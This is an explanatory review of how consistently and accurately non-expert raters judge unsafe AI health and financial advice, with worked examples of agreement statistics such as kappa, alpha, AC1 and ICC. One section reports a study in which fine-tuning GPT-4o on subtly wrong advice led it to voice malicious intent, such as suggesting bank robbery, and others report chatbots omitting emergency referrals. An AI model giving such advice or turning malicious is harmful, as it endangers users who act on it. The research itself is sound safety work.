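# How reliably non-experts identify unsafe AI advice on health and money

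## Who rates AI advice, and what "unsafe" means

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about symptoms, medicines, debts and pensions, and many people act on the answers without asking a professional. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom report using such tools for financial guidance. The people who judge whether the answers are safe are often non-expert raters, who have no professional training in the field, such as crowd workers paid by the task or ordinary users. Researchers want to know whether these raters agree with one another and, separately, whether they are right.

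### Where non-expert ratings enter

Ratings of AI advice are most visible in safety evaluations, where a developer or an outside researcher puts a set of questions to a chatbot and has people mark the answers. What people mark differs from study to study, and some ratings that sound like safety ratings measure something else. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 477 participants each sent a prompt to a health chatbot that replied with false information, for example that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants then rated how credible they found the chatbot, which measures trust rather than whether following the advice could hurt someone.

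Developers also use ratings to train chatbots. To collect preference data, a developer shows raters two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that this model scores highly. A rater who prefers a confident, dangerous answer to a cautious one pushes the chatbot slightly towards giving dangerous advice.

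Some studies use automated judges, which are language models that score other language models' answers. Researchers usually compare the judge's verdicts with people's on a small sample. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), a project on simulated financial advisers, five finance professionals and ten non-professionals with investing experience each compared ten pairs of personalised advice. They preferred the same answer as the judge 78.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Because the comparison only measured preference, a judge could do well on it while missing all the same problems as the people checking it.

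Experts who can rate AI advice are expensive, slow and few. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) had fifteen physicians rate 888 chatbot answers, with only one physician per answer. The lead author paid the research costs personally, and the companies had updated the chatbots by the time the physicians finished. Expert review is even less practical for larger collections. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score 15,555 real health conversations. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), who also used an automated judge, point out in *Safe for Whom?* that clinicians and financial advisers would themselves need extensive training and calibration to rate such advice consistently.

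The distinction between experts and non-experts is also not clear-cut. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study of everyday well-being advice, recruited teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and human-resources staff as "experts", while acknowledging that they might not technically be experts.

### Incorrect advice and unsafe advice

Incorrect advice conflicts with established fact or accepted professional practice, whether or not it could hurt anyone. Unsafe advice could plausibly cause physical, psychological or financial harm to the person who follows it. The two often overlap, but a rater who checks for only one will miss cases of the other.

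Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". The yearly allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings or investment account, is £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure. A saver who relied on it could suffer a modest harm by trying to pay in £5,000 too much and losing the tax-free treatment of the excess.

Advice can also be wrong but harmless. In Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, ChatGPT gave the UK deposit protection limit as £85,000, when it is now £120,000. At worst, someone who believes the lower figure will spread their money over more banks than they need to. Which? found the error worrying, and it is worrying as a sign of out-of-date information.

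The reverse case, correct advice that is unsafe for some of the people who might ask, is harder to spot. Gemini's answer to a question about quickly lowering blood pressure included eating more potassium-rich foods such as fruit and vegetables. This is ordinary dietary advice and good for most people, but a physician working with Draelos and colleagues objected to it because people with chronic kidney disease, or on certain medicines, cannot clear potassium properly and can develop a dangerous heart rhythm.

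If a parent asks how to manage a child's fever, for example, a correct and safe answer recommends fluids and rest, and adds that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care.

Without the part about the baby, the answer would be unsafe, even though everything left in it might still be true. This is harm by omission, and Draelos and colleagues used this case to explain the idea to their physicians. In a worse case they found, Llama sensibly advised the parent of a suicidal child to ask the child directly about any plan, but didn't say to go to the emergency room if the child said yes. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reviewed 128 high-risk ChatGPT conversations and found that 56 lacked a referral to a professional or played down the urgency of the problem. Financial advice can also leave out important facts. The ChatGPT answer with the old deposit limit also recommended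 a savings account paying 4.5%, without mentioning that the rate drops to 2.25% once a temporary bonus ends.

Omissions are especially hard for non-expert raters to spot, because the text contains nothing false to notice and the rater has to know what it should have included.

Few studies record error and harm separately, and doing so is difficult. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* labelled chatbot answers once for hallucination (made-up content) and once for harmfulness. It found a possible link between the two but could not confirm it, because its raters agreed too poorly on what counted as a hallucination.

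### Measuring a rater

A reference label is the judgement, usually from experts, that researchers treat as the right answer for an item. Accuracy is how closely a rater's verdicts match the reference labels. Reliability is how consistent ratings are when the rater or the occasion changes, and the usual statistics for it correct for chance agreement. Neither guarantees the other. For example, if ten people all rate the potassium answer safe but its reference label is "unsafe", their ratings are perfectly reliable and all wrong.

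Accuracy counts missed unsafe answers and wrongly flagged safe answers together, though the two mistakes matter very differently here. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that a rater flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that the rater passes. The base rate, which is the share of rated answers that are unsafe, determines how much each contributes to accuracy.

Suppose 10 of 100 answers are unsafe, a base rate of 10%. A careful rater flags 7 of the unsafe answers and mistakenly flags 9 of the 90 safe ones. The rater's sensitivity is 70%, specificity is 90%, and accuracy is 88%. Someone who marked every answer safe without reading it would be 90% accurate but identify none of the unsafe answers. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the test answers were unsafe.

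### How common unsafe answers are

In the most careful count by physicians, Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots that are now outdated: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama (mostly version 3.1). They put 222 questions to the chatbots through the public web pages between September and December 2024. The questions were common search queries in which a patient seeks advice, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", and covered internal medicine, children's health and women's health. The physicians did not know which chatbot had produced which answer. They called an answer problematic if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would write, then tagged what was wrong with it. They used the tag "unsafe" for answers containing something that could harm a patient who acted on it.

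Claude had the lowest rate of problematic answers, at 21.6%, and Llama the highest, at 43.2%. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o, with Llama at 13.1%. The physicians tagged missing information separately, in between 18% and 22% of each chatbot's answers, so the unsafe figures may leave out some harm by omission. Only one physician rated each answer, so we don't know how often a second would have disagreed. Draelos and colleagues note that the rate of unsafe answers from physicians is also unknown, though they expect it to be far below 5%.

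Most of the figures for newer models come from automated judges, and they vary widely. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella scored conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and the share rated high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. A single poor answer makes the whole conversation high-risk, so the rate is higher than it would be if answers were counted individually. The conversations date from late 2022 to February 2026 and therefore mix old models with newer ones, none later than GPT-5.2. The old models do not explain the result, because the high-risk rate rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria.

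The share of unsafe answers also depends on how people ask. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) tested 14 models over 1,272 conversations. It found that 5.1% of responses were unsafe when the question fitted the medical evidence, and 14.4% when the user brought in a mistaken belief about treatment. The rates varied more between companies, from 1.8% to 36.8%. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, uses a stricter count, which includes any unsafe statement or unsafe omission. On that count, Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers 12.8% of the time, GPT-5.4 47.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.8%.

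These studies measure different things. Their results vary partly because of the models, and partly because the studies differ in the questions they use and in whether they count an omission as unsafe. For ordinary health questions, a working range of 5% to 25% covers most of the results outside *WHBench*, but anyone who tests raters has to establish the base rate for their own set of answers under their own definition.

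The evidence on financial advice is weaker, because the main figures count errors and don't measure harm. Saturn, a firm that sells technology to financial advisers, put 121 money questions to 17 current models, five times each. The models failed 57% of the time, as Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. The best model, Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, and more than half of the failures were incomplete answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or three to four in every hundred answers. Saturn's customers compete with chatbots for clients, which is a reason to read the 57% figure with some care.

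Which? ran a smaller test in which its money experts marked answers from the free versions of five AI tools to 15 common questions. In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Which? journalist Josh Wilson tells Rowe that the tools earned between 58% and 67% of the available marks for factual correctness. Some errors could clearly do harm. When asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini gave an American rule under which insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years, and a traveller who leaves out a condition risks having no cover.

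Other evidence is more favorable to AI advice. Choukhmane and colleagues had about a thousand American adults write their own requests for advice, gave these to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers for life. Most would end up closer to textbook practice than they are now, with larger savings buffers and more money in diversified funds. So an answer that fails Saturn's checklist can presumably still leave its reader better off.

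In the closest study to a direct comparison, Kempermann and colleagues used an automated judge to score health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one seven-point scale. Both fields averaged about 5, or "safe", when the judge had no information about the user, but scores fell when it was told that the user was vulnerable. This kind of scoring misses some faults in financial advice entirely. *One Size Fits None* (2026) documents investment advice that depends mostly on the client's stated appetite for risk and hardly at all on age, income or time horizon. Each recommendation looks reasonable by itself, so a rater who reads answers one at a time can't see the problem.

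### When wrong advice gets into training

A missed error misleads readers of an evaluation's results, and may change the model if it is in training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied an extreme version of the training-data problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a small specialised dataset). For the data, they generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health and personal finance, with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling a person never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and looked plausible.

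The researchers then tested the models on 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to the training topic. Models trained on correct advice behaved normally, but those trained on wrong advice in any of the fields sometimes expressed malicious intent or recommended crimes. One trained only on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on subtle errors led to slightly more of this behavior than training on obvious ones. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent.

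A second experiment comes closer to how ratings are used in training. The model, o3-mini, wrote its own answers rather than learning from prewritten wrong ones, and an automated grader rewarded those that were inaccurate. Broad misbehaviour followed again, in health among other fields.

These experiments don't show what would happen if raters missed a few errors. The researchers deliberately made the datasets wrong and had the grader reward inaccuracy, whereas a fallible rater gets most items right. Their closest test mixed correct health answers with subtly wrong ones. When a quarter of the answers were wrong, the model showed mild misalignment. At 5%, their tests found no misalignment, although an internal signal that they associate with a "toxic persona" had already risen. They caution that misalignment could appear below 25%, because other researchers have corrupted models with much smaller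 shares of bad data, though that data was also chosen deliberately.

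## How agreement between raters is measured

Measuring how well raters agree takes at least two independent ratings of the same answers and a statistic for how closely the ratings match. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) cites a 1988 survey that compared 43 such statistics. The choice of statistic matters most when unsafe answers are rare, because two common statistics can then give values of 0.33 and 0.85 for the same ratings.

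Suppose two non-expert raters, A and B, each judge the same 100 health answers:

| | B says unsafe | B says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says unsafe | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A says safe | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which both raters give the same label, here (4 + 84) / 100 = 88%. With more than two raters, researchers average it over all pairs of raters. It is easy to understand, and James (2026) considers it a useful baseline in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement statistics. But it does not account for matches that occur by chance, and 84 of the 88 matches here are on answers that both raters passed.

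For safety work, it helps to calculate agreement separately for each label. Agreement on "unsafe" is twice the number of joint flags divided by the two raters' total flags, which here is (2 × 4) / (10 + 10) = 40%. When one rater flags an answer, the other also flags it 40% of the time. The same calculation for "safe" gives 168 / 180, or 93%. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, liken these two figures to sensitivity and specificity, though here neither rater's verdict is treated as the correct one.

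### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed comparing the observed agreement with what two raters would reach if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Rater A flags 10% of answers and so does B. If they flagged at random at those rates, they would both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of answers and both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree 82% of the time. With Pₒ for observed agreement and Pₑ for expected agreement:

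κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

The raters' kappa is about 0.33, a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Cohen's kappa suits cases where the same two raters have labelled every answer and the labels have no order. It estimates chance agreement from each rater's own flagging rate, which makes sense when comparing, say, one crowd worker with one nurse.

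### Many raters and missing ratings

Fleiss extended the idea to larger groups in 1971. For each answer, Fleiss' kappa uses the share of pairs of raters who agree. If u raters say "unsafe" and s say "safe", out of r in total, that share is:

[u(u − 1) + s(s − 1)] / [r(r − 1)]

Fleiss' kappa scores each answer by the share of rater pairs that agree on it. When two of five raters flag an answer, 4 of the 10 pairs agree, so the answer scores 0.4. Pₒ is the average of these scores, and Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all ratings. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa. On the 100 answers, Fleiss' kappa is also 0.33, because A and B flag equally often. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for each answer and treats the raters as interchangeable.

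Crowd work is rarely that tidy. Workers leave partway through, and some rate hundreds of answers while others rate five. Krippendorff's alpha copes with this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

In the example, observed disagreement Dₒ is 0.12. Dₑ is the probability that two ratings drawn at random, without replacement, from all 200 (20 "unsafe" and 180 "safe") differ. That is (2 × 20 × 180) / (200 × 199) = 0.181, so alpha is 1 − 0.12 / 0.181, or about 0.34. The difference from 0.33 comes from a correction for small samples, which shrinks as the number of ratings grows. In a textbook chapter, *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, the statistician Kilem Gwet questions whether the correction serves any purpose.

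Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and excludes only answers that have a single rating. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) proposed it as the standard measure of reliability in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. Alpha can also be used to check automated judges. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds a language model to a pool of human annotators and calculates alpha for the mixed group, to see whether the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

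### Gwet's AC1

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) kept the form of kappa but changed the estimate of chance agreement. Gwet reasoned that raters guess on some answers and are certain about the rest, so only guesses can produce chance agreement.

Gwet assumes that a guess is like a coin flip. If at least one of two raters guesses, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two labels, on the view that a near-even split is a sign of guessing. If p is the overall share of "unsafe" ratings, the estimated share of answers involving a guess is 4p(1 − p). Halving this gives the chance term:

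Pₑ = 2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

AC1 is then (0.88 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.85. Observed agreement is unchanged, so the whole difference from kappa comes from using a chance term of 0.18 instead of 0.82. AC1 works for two or more raters, and Gwet's textbook chapter also covers missing ratings.

### Ordered scales

Many studies ask for a grade rather than a yes or no, such as the seven-point safety scale that Kempermann and colleagues used. Ordinary kappa treats ratings of 5 and 6 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 7. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced partial credit for close ratings. With linear weights on a seven-point scale, raters one point apart get 5/6 of full credit. With quadratic weights they get 35/36, and even raters three points apart get 3/4. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret if the study doesn't name the weights. The weights also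 don't depend on where a study draws the line between safe and unsafe. If 4 counts as unsafe and 5 as safe, two raters who choose 4 and 5 get almost full credit despite reaching opposite verdicts.

For ordered scales, alpha uses a different measure of distance and AC1 has a weighted version called AC2, but alpha and AC2 can still differ widely. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators scored fact-checking output from 0 to 10 on six qualities. Alpha averaged 0.157 and AC2 averaged 0.764, although 93% of the paired scores were within two points of each other. When almost every score falls in a narrow band, the disagreement expected by chance is tiny, so small differences between raters are large by comparison and alpha is low.

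### One rater or a panel's average

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the usual choice for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. There are several versions, and James sets out the common ones from a scheme that Shrout and Fleiss published in 1979. Let I be the variance between answers, R the variance between raters in overall strictness, and E everything left over. For raters drawn from a larger pool:

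ICC(2,1) = I / (I + R + E)

ICC(2,k) = I / (I + (R + E) / k)

The "2" in ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) means that every rater scores every answer and that the raters are a sample from a larger population. ICC(2,1) is the reliability of a single rater's score, and ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average of k raters' scores. ICC(2,k) is higher because raters' individual quirks partly cancel out.

The 100 answers show the difference if "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0. I is about 0.03, E is about 0.06, and R is zero because both raters flag ten answers. One rater's reliability is therefore 0.33. This matches kappa because, as *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) showed, Cohen's kappa can also be read as an intraclass correlation. The average of the two raters has a reliability of 0.50. If further raters behaved like these two, a panel of five would reach 0.71 and a panel of ten 0.83.

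Researchers should report the reliability of a single rating or of the panel's average, depending on which they use. If ten people rate a trial batch and one person then rates each of the remaining answers, the reliability of those later ratings is 0.33, not the 0.83 for the average of ten. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that all the raters share.

ICC(3,1) treats the raters as the only ones of interest and measures consistency, so it does not fall when one rater always scores one point lower than another. This makes it a poor fit when the score decides whether an answer counts as unsafe. ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,k) are appropriate when each answer goes to a different random set of crowd workers.

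### The kappa paradox

Now suppose the same two raters judge a different set of 100 answers, and each flags half of them as unsafe. They both say "unsafe" for 44 answers and "safe" for another 44, and each flags 6 that the other calls safe. They still agree on 88 answers.

| Statistic | Number of raters | Missing ratings | Ordered scale | 10% flagged | 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Yes | No | 88% | 88% |
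| Agreement on "unsafe" | Two, or an average over pairs | Yes | No | 40% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | With weights | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | No | No | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | With an extended formula | As AC2 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| ICC(2,1) | Two or more | No | Yes | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| ICC(2,2) | Average of two | No | Yes | 0.50 | 0.86 |

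Kappa can differ widely between two sets of ratings with the same percent agreement, because it measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters reached. Suppose two raters agree on 88% of answers. If both flag half the answers, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so they reached 38 of the remaining 50 points and kappa is 0.76. If both flag a tenth, chance would produce 82%, so they reached 6 of the remaining 18 points and kappa is 0.33. Each disagreement lowers kappa far more in the second case because fewer points remain above chance. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 in *High agreement but low kappa*, and it became known as the kappa paradox.

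They also described a second oddity, in which kappa rises when raters differ in strictness. Suppose all 12 disagreements in the original table came from A flagging answers that B passed. A would then flag 16 answers and B only 4, a worrying difference, yet kappa would rise slightly, from 0.33 to 0.36. Fleiss' kappa would stay at 0.33. Byrt and colleagues recommended in 1993 that anyone reporting kappa also report a bias index and a prevalence index. The bias index is the difference between the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, divided by the number of answers, and the prevalence index is the same calculation for the two kinds of agreement. In the original table the bias index is 0 and the prevalence index is −0.80, which shows that one label dominates.

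Real safety ratings show an extreme form of the paradox, with high raw agreement but low alpha. For *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges*, Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025) collected three ratings from doctors for each of 1,080 answers by older models. They chose alpha because one doctor had rated every answer, while three others had each rated 720. At least two of the three raters agreed in 95.8% of cases. Alpha was 0.27 for the extent of possible harm, 0.18 for its likelihood, and 0.02 for grammar, where 99.8% of answers received the same final label.

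Diekmann and colleagues suggest that the skewed labels make their doctors' agreement look lower than it was. That is partly right, but the 95.8% of cases in which at least two of the three doctors agreed is weak evidence for it. When a question has only two options, such as those about grammar and bias, at least two of three raters must agree whatever they choose. The 66.3% of cases in which all three agreed is more informative.

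In *TAF-MED*, by contrast, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested chatbots with users determined to treat themselves for serious illnesses, and unsafe answers were common, at 26% to 63% depending on the turn of the conversation. An automated judge agreed with the physicians' final labels 94.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.895. If chance agreement had been 82%, as in the 100-answer example, the same 94.3% would have given a kappa of only 0.68.

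### Kappa or AC1 when unsafe answers are rare

Statisticians disagree about whether kappa's dependence on the base rate, the proportion of answers that are unsafe, is a fault. Gwet's best argument that it is rests on varying the base rate while keeping the raters the same. Two raters who each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and who make their mistakes independently, agree 82% of the time whatever the base rate. By Gwet's formulas, their kappa is 0.64 when half the answers are unsafe, 0.39 when a tenth are, and 0.07 when one in a hundred is. On this view, a statistic meant to describe the raters should not fall almost to zero when they are no worse at the task.

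Gwet also ran a simulation in which 95% of cases belonged to one category and each rater guessed 5% of the time. Kappa averaged 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was less than 1% below.

In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) reply that the "true" reliability in that simulation comes from the same theory of guessing that produced AC1, so AC1 was bound to be close to it. The simulation also assumes that a rater who isn't guessing is always correct, which is generous for non-experts judging medical advice, who may be confident but wrong.

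Vach and Gerke's strongest objection concerns how AC1 behaves when raters agree as little as possible. If A and B in the example each flagged ten answers but never the same one, they would agree on 80 answers, all "safe", which is the lowest agreement possible at those flagging rates. Kappa would be −0.11, but AC1 would be 0.76, only slightly below the average of about 0.78 it would have if both raters flagged ten answers at random. They trace this to AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p), which is the rate at which two unrelated raters would be expected to *disagree*, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement.

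Gwet's theoretical reply is that kappa's chance term is a real probability of agreement only if the two raters' verdicts are independent, which they plainly are not when the raters mostly agree. Defenders of kappa can accept this, because they use independence as a benchmark without claiming that it describes how people rate. Vach and Gerke answer the complaint about base rates by arguing that any reasonable measure has to depend on how common the rated feature is.

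For catching unsafe advice, the case for kappa is stronger. In the example with a 1% base rate, a second rater would confirm only about one in six of the first rater's flags, so the low kappa of 0.07 is fair. Gwet's own illustration of the paradox also supports kappa. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, but they use the rare category seven times between them and never for the same person. Their chance-corrected score is slightly below zero. Gwet regards that score as plainly at odds with the data, but it would be the useful one if the rare category meant "unsafe advice".

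AC1 also treats uneven labels as a sign that raters were certain, which is doubtful for crowd work. Workers who mark nearly everything "safe" to finish quickly produce very uneven labels without being certain. When raters flag 10% of items, AC1 can only range from 0.76 to 1, so it adds little to percent agreement.

Gwet is right that a kappa on its own can mislead. It should not be used to compare raters across sets of answers with different base rates. If health and financial answers had different base rates, a kappa of 0.3 on the health answers and 0.6 on the financial answers would not show that people judge financial advice more consistently. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a third statistic, Bangdiwala's B, which stays close to observed agreement when labels are skewed. B is 0.86 in the example and would still be 0.78 if the raters never flagged the same answer, so it has the same weakness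 as AC1. Agreement on "unsafe" is easier to interpret than kappa, AC1 or B because it falls to zero when no flags match.

### What counts as good agreement

Most papers describe these numbers in words using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. A kappa below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but journals and dataset builders have often treated 0.6 as a pass mark.

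On this scale, agreement on the 100 answers is "fair" by kappa but "almost perfect" by AC1, and two raters who never flag the same answer have "substantial" agreement by AC1. The labels also differ on real ratings. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for the same disorder. Landis and Koch wrote their labels for kappa, and Vach and Gerke argue against applying them to AC1 at all.

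The labels given to agreement scores are unreliable even for kappa, because the score raters can reach depends on the task. Wong and colleagues report that kappa-type values usually fall between 0.2 and 0.4 for judgments of whether online comments are toxic, and between 0.3 and 0.5 for user preferences. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would reject nearly all such data without showing whether the raters were careless, the instructions were vague or the question was hard.

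### Comparing two pools of raters

Wong and colleagues instead propose having a second group of people rate the same items and comparing the two groups' ratings. This suits the central question about non-experts, whether a crowd's ratings can substitute for those of physicians or financial advisers.

Their method, cross-replication reliability, adapts kappa so that each pair of ratings contains one from each pool. Observed disagreement Dₒ is how often a crowd rating and an expert rating of the same answer differ. Expected disagreement Dₑ is how often they differ when the ratings are paired across all answers, regardless of which answer they belong to. The result, called cross-kappa, is κₓ = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ. Raters who disagree among themselves will also disagree with outsiders, so a second step allows for this:

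normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(reliability of pool 1 × reliability of pool 2)

A value near 1 means the pools differ from each other no more than their own members do.

Wong and colleagues tested the method on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by paid raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For "sadness", the kappa was 0.51 among raters in Mexico City and 0.52 among those in Budapest, and the cross-kappa was 0.47, so raters in the two cities used the label in much the same way. For "contentment", the kappa was 0.45 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur, but the cross-kappa was −0.03. Raters within each city were fairly consistent, but the two groups applied the label to different videos. A researcher who hired raters in only one city could not have seen this.

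Suppose crowd workers judging health advice have a kappa of 0.50, physicians have 0.60, and the cross-kappa between the two groups is 0.20. The normalised value is 0.20 / √(0.50 × 0.60), or 0.37. The crowd workers are almost as consistent as the physicians, but they are applying a different idea of what is unsafe. This measure requires at least two expert ratings per answer for a sample of the answers, but it doesn't require a single correct label for every answer, which is an advantage where experts disagree.

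Wong and colleagues suggest that a crowd with a much higher kappa than the experts may be colluding, or following instructions that oversimplify the task. A crowd with a much lower kappa may have vague instructions or unevenly qualified members, or may simply be more diverse.

The method has not been properly tested on rare labels, which Wong and colleagues list as future work. The normalised figure can also be high when the kappas behind it are very low. For "awe", kappa was only 0.12 among raters in Mexico City and 0.12 among raters in Budapest. The cross-kappa between the two cities was 0.08, which becomes 0.69 after normalising. Small errors in such low numbers would change the normalised figure a lot.

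### How many answers and raters

All these statistics are estimates from a sample, and when a label is rare, they can depend on only a few answers. In the 100-answer example, A and B together flag only 16 different answers. Gwet's variance formulas give a 95% confidence interval for kappa of 0.04 to 0.62, which runs from "slight" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. The interval for AC1 is narrower, at 0.77 to 0.94, partly because AC1 can vary only a little at this flagging rate. For agreement on "unsafe", the interval is roughly 13% to 67%.

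The two raters would need to judge about 850 answers to narrow kappa's interval to plus or minus 0.1, nearly as many as the physicians in Draelos and colleagues' study rated in total. With the balanced set, they would need about 160. For this reason, *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* advises researchers who can choose their cases to balance positive and negative ones. The resulting kappa applies to the balanced set, and the same raters would have a lower kappa on ordinary chatbot traffic.

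Sample sizes based on standard advice can be too small for safety ratings. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a medical imaging study, used a published table to arrive at a sample size of 59 cases, assuming a null kappa of 0.50 and 90% power. If 10% of chatbot answers were unsafe, a sample of 59 would include about six unsafe ones. For weighted kappa, Cicchetti and Fleiss's *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* found that 20 to 100 cases were enough for a valid significance test, depending on the number of points on the scale. Estimating kappa precisely is much more demanding. Small samples can also make confidence intervals too narrow. In Gwet's simulation, kappa's real variance was nearly five times the formula's estimate with 20 cases, though the two almost matched with 100.

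Having raters judge more answers does not make up for having too few raters. In *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008), Gwet points out that the usual formulas account for the choice of items but not the choice of raters. The interval of 0.04 to 0.62 therefore covers only the agreement A and B might reach on other answers, and agreement between two other crowd workers could fall outside it. Agreement also varied between pairs of doctors in Diekmann and colleagues' study, where alpha for the extent of possible harm was about zero for some pairs and 0.29 for others.

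The ICC formula gives a rough estimate of how many raters are needed. If one rater's reliability is 0.33, averaging the ratings of eight raters gives a reliability of 0.8, and averaging eighteen gives 0.9. A study meant to describe non-experts in general should therefore recruit many people who each rate a modest number of answers, with several people rating each answer.

### What to report

The table of counts is the most useful thing a study can publish, because readers can calculate every two-rater statistic from its four numbers. With more raters, the equivalent is the anonymised individual ratings. Averages and majority verdicts alone are not enough, because they don't show how much the raters disagreed.

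Readers also need to know who the raters were, how many rated each answer, how the researchers chose the answers, and whether the raters gave their ratings before discussing them. Jamil and Schmitt's procedure is a good model. Their two physicians labelled the same 400 conversations separately, in different random orders, without seeing which model had written them or the automated judge's decisions. The researchers kept the physicians' agreement with each other separate from the judge's agreement with the final labels, and reported the judge's results for each label.

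No single coefficient is enough to describe agreement between raters. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends reporting kappa with figures for each label and, for numerical ratings, the ICC with the average size of the error. The report should name the exact version of each coefficient, including any weights and whether an ICC applies to one rater or to an average of several. It should also say whether the confidence interval accounts for the choice of raters, and include cross-kappa if experts have rated part of the set.

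A short report on the 100 answers could read: "Two crowd workers independently rated 100 answers. Each flagged 10 as unsafe, and both flagged the same 4. They agreed on 88% of answers overall. Agreement was 40% on 'unsafe' and 93% on 'safe'. Cohen's kappa was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.62, for these two raters only)."

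## Why agreement is not accuracy, and what pooling raters does

When several people who have not conferred give an answer the same label, it is natural to trust the label. The reasoning runs like this:

1. The raters judged separately, so nobody copied anyone else.
2. They agreed more often than chance would produce, so something they had in common led them to the same verdicts.
3. What they had in common was the answer in front of them, and whether it was safe.
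4. Their shared verdict is therefore probably right.

The argument fails at step 3 because raters share more than the answers they read. They may hold the same misconception, such as the belief that extra potassium is good for everyone, or react to the same surface cue, such as a confident tone or a closing line about seeing a doctor. Either can produce high agreement on wrong labels.

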